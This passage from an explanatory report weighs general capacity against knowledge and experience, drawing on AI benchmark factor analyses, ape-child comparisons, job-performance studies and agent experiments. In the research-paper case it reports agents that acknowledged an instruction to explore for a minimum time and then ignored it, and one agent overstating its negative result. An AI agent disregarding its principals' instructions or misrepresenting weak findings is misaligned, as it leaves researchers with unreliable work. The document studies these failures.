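The ratings had the biggest advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, where a good explanation should help most. They worked less well there for the best model, OpenAI's o1, whose figure fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Few of the questions were hard enough to challenge o1, so there was little evidence about where it would fail. Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports that the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which does not mean that 88% of the predictions were right.

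Larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length did better at quantitative and logical reasoning. Those reasoning models were also better at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, even at 7 billion weights, although only about 300 questions tested understanding of other minds. In the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only marginally more able than the second-largest. Unlike the comparison of two model sizes by Xi and colleagues, these results begin to separate knowledge from general capacity. They suggest that knowledge and reasoning improve through different means, though the models also differed in other ways.

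Demand ratings are weaker than the four-way experiment in one respect, because nobody varied the demands independently. Questions that require logical reasoning also tend to require abstraction, and the ratings for the two had a correlation above 0.8, so a model that fails on such questions may lack either ability. The scales also don't cover tools, local information or experience on the job, because nearly all the questions are self-contained text. The ratings are most useful for separating a model's knowledge from its reasoning before a researcher decides which resource to add.

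The ratings could reduce the work in that next step. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to select smaller sets of test questions, which would help a researcher who has to run every question under four conditions.

### A chess app with illegal positions

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro to build a web page for practising three chess endgames, each winnable in one move. None of the models could do it reliably from a single request. They wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but usually set up invalid positions. In one, it was White's turn and Black was already in check, which can't happen in a legal game.

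Claude Code had already imported chess libraries that could have detected the error, so a missing tool can't explain the failure. Even after several failures, it kept composing positions itself without using the libraries to check them. Mineault and colleagues blame weak metacognition, meaning that the agent did not monitor its own work and notice what it was bad at, and a lack of flexibility, because it stuck with a method that wasn't working. They accept that later models may not make this mistake.

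The agent may instead have been unable to tell that the position was illegal, or it may have been able to tell but never checked. A researcher could show it one of its own positions and ask whether the position is legal. If it answered correctly, it had the knowledge but failed to apply it.

The next step would be to run a weaker and a stronger model with and without a general reminder to test finished work using the software already installed. If the reminder fixed the app for both models, they probably lacked only the habit of testing their work. If it helped only the stronger model, the benefit of the reminder would depend on the model's capacity. Telling the models to validate every position with the chess library would be less informative, because whoever wrote that instruction would already have diagnosed the problem. Giving them legal positions would be even less informative, because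 it would remove the part of the job that the agent failed at.

Even finding that a model lacks a habit doesn't show which view is right. Mineault and colleagues describe the missing abilities as general, but think models lack them because the training data rarely shows people monitoring their own thoughts. If they are right, better training data would fix the problem. Practice can change how often a model checks its work, as it did for the model that Mehta and colleagues trained.

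Mineault and colleagues also look for poor self-correction in METR's data on longer tasks. If an agent has the same chance p of getting each step right and never recovers from an error, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. The tasks it completes 80% of the time would then be about a third as long as those it completes half the time, because ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had roughly that ratio. The ratio is about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, and 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means success declines more gradually as tasks get longer, as it would if the agent corrected some of its mistakes.

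Between GPT-4 and Mythos, the time horizon grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio stayed about the same. Mineault and colleagues infer that newer models make fewer errors per step but haven't become much better at recovering from them. This is uncertain because a mixture of tasks with different error rates would also lower the ratio, even if the models never corrected a mistake. Researchers could test recovery directly by planting an error halfway through a task and seeing whether the agent finds it.

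### Research papers that the original authors rejected

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had much more to work with. Each received a research question from a paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect that a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built to handle. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agents had written.

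The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was the bug in their harness. Of the 11 collaborators who made predictions about this beforehand, 9 expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve.

On a scale from 1 to 6, the researchers gave the agents' paper on personas a 2 and the one on data a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the researchers' own early ideas, but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The agent working on data abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. Viet Nguyen,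 who reviewed that paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy".

Kirgis and colleagues did not run the full four-way experiment, but their records rule out some explanations. Both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so they probably did not fail for lack of money to run the model. Ignorance of the papers' flaws doesn't explain the failure either, because AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, including the hand-picked data. The agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded mainly by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, although they could have started again.

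After the pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to spend a minimum amount of time exploring. The agents acknowledged the rule but later ignored it. More reasoning improved the literature reviews and the writing, but the same kinds of failure remained. The instructions may have contributed to one of the faults, because they required a paper and did not let an agent report that it had found nothing worth publishing.

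Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on data with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. That agent found a real dataset instead of relying almost entirely on artificial changes, but it also ran experiments that were too small and produced nothing new. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, so money may have limited this attempt. The model and the harness changed together, so their effects can't be separated, but the two results make it less likely that the failure was specific to one model or harness.

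The results fit the general-capacity view, which predicts that an agent will make bad choices even with good tools. They also fit Patel's view, because researchers learn which flaws are fatal by having papers rejected, and these agents had no such experience. The AI reviews listed serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the failures show a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to let go of an early conclusion. Some members of the core team, which includes Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself beyond control, as the paper acknowledges. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods.

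A better test would give a weaker and a stronger model the records of earlier research projects, including failed experiments and reviews, and compare each with a copy that had no records. Another group of agents could receive only a short list of lessons from those projects, to test whether the experience contains anything an expert can't write down. Researchers new to each topic could attempt the same questions with the same time and budget. If they also produced papers that deserved rejection, the agents' failure would be little evidence of a gap between AI systems and people.

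Testing ten research questions under four conditions would take 40 runs. At $3,000 each, the models alone would cost as much as $120,000. The original authors would also have to spend days reviewing the results.

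## What comparisons among humans and apes show

Arguments about AI often start from a claim about people. Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to better brains, while Henrich attributes more of it to knowledge that people hand down. Researchers have tested parts of both claims on apes, young children and people at work. As with the AI agents, the main difficulty is changing one factor while keeping the others the same.

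### Apes and small children

Comparing an adult human with an adult chimpanzee can't separate the effects of having a human brain from those of decades of contact with human culture. A child of two and a half has a human brain but can't yet read and hasn't been to school. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave 105 German children of that age the same 16 tasks as 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia, and had grown up in close contact with people.

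Ten of the tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward as it changed places or choosing the larger of two quantities. The other six were social. For example, the tester looked at something to see whether the child or ape followed her gaze.

If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better at both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues propose the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans evolved a special set of skills for learning from and communicating with other people, and that children use these skills to acquire most of their other abilities later. If they are right, children aged two and a half should be ahead only in the social tasks.

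| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks, average** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks, average** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' goals and perceptions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

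The averages fit the prediction very well, but two tasks strongly influence them. In the learning task, the tester solved a simple problem whose solution wasn't obvious, and the child or ape then tried it. This task had only three trials, but it makes up a third of the social score and accounts for about two-thirds of the children's lead over the chimpanzees. Without it, the children's average social score would be about 20 points higher than the chimpanzees' instead of 38.

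The tie in the physical tasks depends partly on a single trial, in which the subject had to use a stick to reach a reward. In that trial, 74% of chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of children. The children did better in the other three causality tasks. For instance, they used a noise to locate the reward 85% of the time, compared with 61% for chimpanzees. Without the stick trial, the children lead in the physical tasks by about 73% to 67%.

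Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the children did better than the apes on causality. They accept that the distinctive human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be closer to a general ability than to a specifically social one.

Another worry is that the testers were human. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies found no evidence that this affected performance on the social tasks, and that the children were shyer than the apes. But they also note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones. Long familiarity with people may therefore help an animal on social tasks even if it isn't especially clever.

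The battery may also be too coarse to detect differences in general capacity. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave it to 18 macaques and baboons in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, and the results were largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Either monkeys, ravens and apes are about equally intelligent, or the tasks are too coarse to detect the differences. If the tasks are too coarse, a tie between chimpanzees and children is weak evidence that the two have equal capacity.

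Even a perfect set of tests would have shown little about adult humans. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half and their brains had years of growth ahead. If human adults outperform chimpanzees on physical tasks, it might be because their brains have matured or because of what they have learned, and testing children at two and a half can't show which.

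The experiment bears on Yudkowsky's claim that apes could make little use of speech and writing. These apes had spent years around people and still almost never solved a problem by watching somebody else do it, so exposure to a culture isn't enough to produce that ability. But the ability is a specific one, closer to learning efficiency than to reasoning, and a species could have gained it without becoming better at everything.

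Intelligence and culture may also have evolved together. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. In zoos, under similar conditions, the Sumatrans solved problems better. Forss and colleagues suggest that when animals have more chances to learn from one another, evolution favours brains that learn better in general, including when the animal is alone. If that happened to our ancestors, there may be no clear answer to whether intelligence or culture set humans apart from apes.

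### Knowledge that works without understanding

Newcomers to an environment can be compared with the people who already live there, who have the same kind of brain but more local knowledge. Robert Burke and William Wills led an expedition across Australia and died in 1861 at Cooper Creek, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers had eaten nardoo, a fern whose spores the Yandruwandha made into food. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and one theory is that the explorers prepared it wrongly and slowly became deficient in the vitamin. John King, the only member of their party to survive, did so by living with the Yandruwandha.

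Henrich uses cases like this one to support his argument. The explorers had ordinary human brains and strong reasons to find a solution, but they failed. However, they were exhausted and already short of food, while the Yandruwandha had lifelong experience of the place and many people to share the work. The case shows that human-level general capacity can be far from enough, but not how much of the difference between the two groups came from knowledge about nardoo.

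In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich argued that a society can also lose know-how if it has too few people. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeological evidence suggests that Tasmanians later stopped making bone tools and catching fish. In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but now and then someone does better, by luck or insight:

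average change in skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α measures how far copies tend to fall short, β measures how much they vary, and N is the number of learners. If α is seven times β, skill improves in groups of more than about 615 learners and declines in smaller ones, even though nobody has become less intelligent.

Critics dispute both the Tasmanian example and Henrich's model. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' tools may have been adequate for their conditions. If so, they may have given up fishing because other food was a better use of their time. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the evidence doesn't support population size as a general explanation for changes in the complexity of past cultures. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence by itself, though Henrich's broader argument doesn't depend on it.

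Laboratory experiments can test part of that argument. In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues asked people to make a wheel roll down a sloping track as fast as possible by moving weights along its four spokes. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* describes the set-up as a chain of five people, each representing a generation and passing results to the next. People late in the chains produced faster wheels than those at the start, but were no better at predicting which of two wheels would be faster.

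In a second set of chains, participants also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but this didn't make the wheels any faster. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and how they are balanced at the start, and people who received a theory about one of these tended to neglect the other. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, concludes that a technology can improve just by people selectively copying successful solutions.

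The psychologist Steven Pinker explains human success differently. He thinks humans occupy a "cognitive niche", overcoming the defences of plants and animals by reasoning about cause and effect. A hunter can devise a new trap in an afternoon, while the prey needs many generations to evolve a response. Language and cooperation evolved alongside this ability because one person can share a good idea without losing it. On this account, people copy one another so much because somebody has usually worked out something useful.

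François Osiurak and colleagues also emphasise reasoning, especially about how objects act on one another. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* notes that two studies using the same wheel framework reached opposite conclusions. One found that better understanding of the technology led to greater improvement. In another experiment, people built baskets without having seen one made, and made better ones in later attempts. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* takes their success as a sign that causal reasoning matters, at least for simple technology that people can understand by looking at it.

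The wheel is easy to improve without understanding it, because it has only a few settings and participants learn within seconds exactly how fast it went. Someone also had to design the wheel and track before the experiment began. Derex and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a technology can improve without anyone understanding it, but not that most technologies improved that way.

Understanding should matter more when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes this point about Henrich's manioc example. A cook who doesn't know what each step is for may not know what to do if the usual materials run out. Similarly, a bookkeeper who repeats last year's steps without knowing why will do well until Congress changes a deduction.

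### Ability and experience at work

Employers have compared general ability with experience for about a century. Occupational psychologists usually report how well something predicts job performance as a correlation, which they call its validity. A validity of 0 means no predictive power, and 1 means perfect prediction. Performance usually means a supervisor's rating.

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on predicting job performance. It gave general cognitive ability a validity of 0.51 and job experience 0.18, and called ability the best predictor for people who had never done the job before. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that many such figures were too high.

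| Predictor | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Most of the disagreement about cognitive ability is over one step in the calculation. The studies behind the 0.51 figure found an average correlation of only 0.28. Correcting for unreliable supervisor ratings raised it to 0.36, and then correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51.

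Range restriction occurs when the people in a study vary less than the people an employer chooses among. Suppose a firm hires only applicants who score in the top half on an ability test. Its employees now have fairly similar scores, so other things explain most of the differences in their work, and the test looks less useful than it was for choosing between applicants. The standard correction for this case is:

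corrected correlation = rU ÷ √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among employees, and U is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among employees. With r at 0.36 and U at 1.5, the result is about 0.50, close to the published figure.

Sackett and colleagues object that the employers in these studies had not used the test to hire anyone. Most of the people who took it already had the job, perhaps because they had done well in an interview. Hiring the top half of applicants by their test scores would reduce the spread of those scores to 60% of what it was. Hiring by some other method usually leaves at least 90%, even if that method correlates 0.50 with the test, which is about the highest correlation they could find. A U of 1.5 would require a correlation of 0.80 or more. They therefore dropped the second correction and combined several large sets of studies to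 get 0.31.

Their critics reply that scores did vary less among employees than in the whole workforce, and that the cause doesn't matter. Weak employees leave, strong ones get promoted, and people move into jobs that suit them. But an employer chooses among applicants, not from the whole workforce. The critics estimate that applicants vary about 10% less than the population, which would lower U from 1.5 to 1.35 and make the corrected figure about 0.46.

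In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, Sackett and colleagues support the correction when researchers have the necessary information, but the original studies usually didn't record how the employees had been hired. They think that leaving the correction out in those cases underestimates validity only modestly. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) gives an even lower validity, 0.22, for data from this century. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) have since published a defence of ability testing.

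Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in job performance associated with the predictor. For cognitive ability, that share is 26% if the correlation is 0.51 and 5% if it is 0.22. Even the highest estimate leaves most of the variation between workers unexplained, although some of the remainder comes from things like motivation, which are neither general intelligence nor accumulated knowledge, tools and experience.

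The 0.18 mostly measured time in the current job, while the 0.07 measured relevant experience before the person was hired, so the lower figure doesn't mean that people learn little on the job. The 0.07 is the figure an employer needs when reading applications, but Patel's argument is about the 0.18. The difference may arise because experience in one workplace helps less in another, as he would expect. But people who are bad at a job often leave it, which would make those who stay look better even if they had learned nothing.

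Both figures also miss much of what beginners learn. Someone may be far better at a job after six months than on her first day, while the difference between ten years of experience and fifteen may be slight. If a study includes few beginners, experience will seem to matter little because nearly everyone in it has already made the largest gains.

Tests of job knowledge measure what people have learned rather than time spent. Sackett and colleagues give them a validity of 0.40 when the test matches the job, higher than their figure for cognitive ability. This difference doesn't establish that knowledge matters more than ability, because ability may improve performance largely by helping people acquire job knowledge. Scores on the two kinds of test have a correlation of 0.48, so people with high ability tend to know more about their jobs.

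US military data come closer to the four-way test. They cover 10,088 people in 31 occupations and include test scores, time in service and job performance. The effect of experience on performance was about the same whatever a person's test score, so experience did not make up for low scores. But length of service wasn't assigned at random, and the armed forces had already rejected applicants with the lowest scores.

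### Practice at chess and in the laboratory

Chess is useful for studying expertise because players' ratings measure their skill precisely. *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) considers it beyond doubt that field-specific knowledge and skills account for much of the difference between experts. How much general ability adds is still an open question, and answering it requires a study that measures both general ability and field-specific knowledge and skills.

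In *Does chess need intelligence?* (2007), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet studied intelligence, practice and chess skill in 57 young players. Practice had the largest influence on skill, but intelligence still explained some of the differences after the researchers accounted for practice. Among the 23 best players, intelligence made no significant difference. The more intelligent players in this group tended to be slightly weaker, but they had also practised less.

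Studying only the best players could produce this pattern. A child can reach that level by learning quickly or by practising a great deal, so the fast learners among the best players will often have practised less. Someone who studied only these players might conclude that intelligence doesn't help in chess, even though it may have helped some of them become so good. The same mistake is possible in any study of people who have already succeeded, including accountants and research scientists.

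Practice also matters in laboratory work, which takes much manual skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do eight weeks of laboratory tasks with either access to AI models or only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that was not significant. People with AI tended to get further through the individual steps, and the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

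On biology tasks done entirely at a computer, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The contrast with the laboratory trial fits the idea that access to knowledge helps less when a job also requires physical practice. But the studies used different tasks and participants. Both groups in the laboratory trial could also look things up and practise, so it measured only what AI added. Newer models might add more than those of mid-2025.

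### What differences among people can reveal about machines

The workplace correlations with performance, 0.31 for ability and 0.07 for experience, should not be read as a ranking of causes, because a correlation depends on how much the people in the study vary. The formula for range restriction shows how large this effect can be. If a group varied in ability five times as much as the people in these studies, and each unit of ability still made the same difference to performance, the correlation of 0.31 would become 0.85. Likewise, if the group varied five times as much in relevant experience, the 0.07 would become 0.33.

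Chimpanzees, people and AI systems may differ from one another by much more than employees do. A modest correlation among employees is therefore poor evidence that greater general capacity would do little for an AI system, but it isn't evidence that greater capacity would do a lot either. The calculation assumes that the benefit continues at the same rate far beyond the range of human ability, and nobody has data on that. If clever people are already close to a limit, as Chollet suggests, the benefit would not continue at that rate.

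Studies of employees are least informative about abilities that every employee has. If all the accountants in a study can remember what a client told them yesterday, this memory won't correlate with their performance, even though none of them could do the job without it. Patel thinks current AI systems lack an ability this basic. Comparing good accountants with bad ones can't show whether he is right, because the bad ones have it too.

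## Whether AI abilities rise and fall together

Researchers can compare hundreds of AI models on the same tests. If one general capacity explains most of a model's success, a model that beats another at mathematics should usually beat it at law and programming too. If developers instead build up each skill separately, a model could be excellent at programming and bad at law, and its score on one test would be a poor guide to its score on the other.

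Psychologists have studied this question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general factor, g, influenced all the scores.

### How to find a common factor

Suppose four models take three tests. The scores are invented.

| Model | Released | Mathematics | Programming | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
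| A | 2023 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 2023 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 2025 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| D | 2025 | 80 | 60 | 80 |

Mathematics has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other tests, and programming and law have a correlation of 0.6. Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. It first puts the tests on a common scale, so that a test with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. Here the best weights are:

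first component = 0.61 × mathematics + 0.56 × programming + 0.56 × law

This one number accounts for 82% of the variation in the table and ranks the models from A at the bottom to D at the top. The second component, the difference between programming and law, accounts for another 13%. It separates B and C, which are relatively good at programming, from A and D, which are relatively good at law. A third component accounts for the rest.

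If the three tests had been unrelated, each component would have accounted for a third of the variation. The first component's share therefore depends on how many tests there are. If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, that share is:

(1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

When r is 0.5, the first component accounts for 67% of the variation in three tests but 52% in thirty, so percentages from different studies are only roughly comparable. Many studies use factor analysis, a related method that treats each score as a mixture of hidden abilities shared by several tests and a remainder specific to that test. Its percentages can differ from those of principal components even on the same data.

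Neither method identifies a cause. If a researcher compares each model only with the other one from its year, the model that is better at programming is worse at law in both years, and mathematics no longer correlates with either. The general factor in the table came entirely from the difference between 2023 and 2025. Between those years, developers may have raised a single general capacity or improved three unrelated skills.

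### What studies of language models have found

In the first large study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but three factors fitted the scores better than one. The researchers interpreted the factors as comprehension (33% of the variation), predicting the next piece of text (31%) and reasoning (17%). Larger models tended to do better on all three. Models that had been through instruction tuning, which is further training in following instructions, tended to reason better but predict text worse. This is not very surprising, because instruction tuning deliberately moves a model away from plain text prediction. The researchers caution that their statistical model fitted somewhat poorly, as they expected with so few language models.

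A much larger sample gave a stronger general factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, began with 3,862 models from a public website, removed those too similar to others, and kept 591. Across 12 tests, the average correlation was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. In people, the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation. Part of the difference may come from the tests. Many had hundreds of questions, and models don't get tired or distracted, so there was less random error to weaken the correlations. The tests were also more alike than those in a full set of cognitive tests for people, since none measured spatial ability.

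Training compute closely tracks this general factor among models built in the same way, as Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They studied 77 models from 21 families, each made up of models of different sizes that share a training recipe. On eight benchmarks, the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. Within a family, the relationship was close to a straight line:

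general capability ≈ a + b × log(training compute)

Multiplying compute by ten therefore adds about the same amount of capability each time. The numbers a and b differ between families, so some families get more capability than others from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from the scores of weaker models on simpler tests.

The research group Epoch AI uses this tendency to put models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its level on the index. The index can therefore compare models from different years, even if the benchmarks used for the older model are now too easy. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable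 in its own field.

The size of a gap on this scale has no simple meaning. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not necessarily the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130. Placing people on the same scale is even harder, because most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern.

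Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) reports that a single component accounted for about half the variation in the data behind the index, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks. A second component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but relatively bad at vision and very advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, which seems to reflect Anthropic's focus on agents that write software. Many models had not been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from similar cases, which may have made the models look more consistent than they are.

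Two studies from 2026 also found a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The study treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which may measure the same thing. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks.

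The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to newer models. On four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 but 64% for those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The second figure comes from four models, and Krakauer calls his results provisional. The newer models also scored close to the maximum on some benchmarks, and scores that are so similar weaken correlations, as range restriction did in the studies of employees.

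Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks, which left remainders with an average correlation of −0.24. He takes the mostly negative correlations as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but arithmetic alone would produce almost the same average. The first component weights the five benchmarks nearly equally, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero, and five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The correlations between particular pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with difficult science questions (0.59), and school mathematics with programming (0.53).

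### Why scores might rise together

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all that work at once.

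Progress over time explains part of the general factor. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering long periods will correlate more strongly, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Krakauer tested this by predicting each model's benchmark scores from its release date, then analysing how far its actual scores were above or below those predictions. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Most of this general factor remained after he allowed for release dates, unlike the one in the invented table.

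Model size explains another part of the correlation between tasks. In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) examined 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems. After he controlled for the number of weights in each model, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, but models that did unusually well for their size on one task still tended to do so on others.

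Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in such studies is mostly a stand-in for size. In an ordinary factor analysis of his data, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In his own model, which includes size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. However, he also converted the scores from percentages to a scale based on odds. With that change alone, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%. The new scale therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference. Whether a study finds one large factor or two can thus depend on how it expresses the scores.

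Models with the same number of weights can still differ in how much they learned in training. Suppose a developer trains one model on ten times as much text as another. The first will be trained on more law, chemistry and computer code, and will probably do better in all three, even if nothing it learns about law helps it with chemistry. A factor analysis would show a strong general factor, but the cause would be a larger stock of knowledge. The same could happen if a developer buys practice exercises in twenty fields at once.

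Ilić and Gignac ask whether they have found general intelligence or only general achievement. They cite the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who argued in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, that Watson's builders had designed it for that game. He said a better test would be a new set of IQ questions that they had not prepared it for. Ilić and Gignac used public benchmarks, none of which measured fluid reasoning well. They had expected to find a separate factor for fluid reasoning but did not, and they could hardly have settled whether one exists with those tests. They also lacked data on how much text most of the models had trained on.

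Overlap between tests could also produce a general factor, as in Hanson's account of the brain's modules. Godfrey Thomson made much the same argument about Spearman's g in 1916. For language models, the shared abilities might include understanding the question, doing arithmetic and following formatting instructions. These are useful in many jobs, so a model that improves at all of them is more capable in practice, even without any single underlying capacity. But these improvements might not help much with a task that needs other abilities.

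### Uneven abilities

A general factor describes differences between models. If every model scored 30 points lower on law, the correlations would stay the same, and so would the general factor. Models' abilities can therefore rise and fall together even if their strengths and weaknesses are very different from a person's.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compared models with a well-educated adult in ten areas to measure that unevenness. They took the areas from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which expands Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallised intelligence into a longer list of broad abilities. Each area is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 would count as AGI.

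| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Seven areas improved, but by very different amounts. GPT-4 had most of the points for general knowledge but none for reasoning about new problems, so knowledge does not guarantee this kind of reasoning. Reasoning then improved by 7 points and knowledge by 1, although knowledge had little room to rise. This pattern is hard to explain if models only accumulate facts. It fits better with Zhou and colleagues' demand ratings, in which knowledge and reasoning improved through different means. The gain in hearing depended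 on developers giving the model a way to take in sound, without which no model can judge a musical rhythm, however capable it is in general.

Neither model could store long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) breaks this down further, with scores of zero for linking new pieces of information, for remembering stories and events, and for recalling something word for word after a delay. The first of these categories includes applying a user's preferences and corrections consistently over time without a reminder. An agent with that ability would need to be told only once about the owner's personal card.

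A factor analysis would miss this weakness, because an ability that every model lacks can't correlate with anything, just as the memory that all accountants share can't. Until some models have long-term memory and others don't, the general factor can't show whether more capable models would also be better at it.

The totals are less informative than the separate scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting every area equally. A system could get 9 points for speed and none for storing long-term memories, but he doubts that a system unable to retain new information between sessions should count as generally intelligent. He adds that models compensate for this weakness with long context windows and software that looks up earlier material. An agent's score for long-term memory would depend on whether the examiner counted its saved notes as part of the system.

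### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

The most direct test would compare models trained with the same compute on different data. A developer could train a small and a large model on ordinary text, then train another of each size on the same text with everything about tax and accounting replaced by other material. Models of the same size would use the same compute. The developer would then test all four on tax problems that state every rule needed to solve them.

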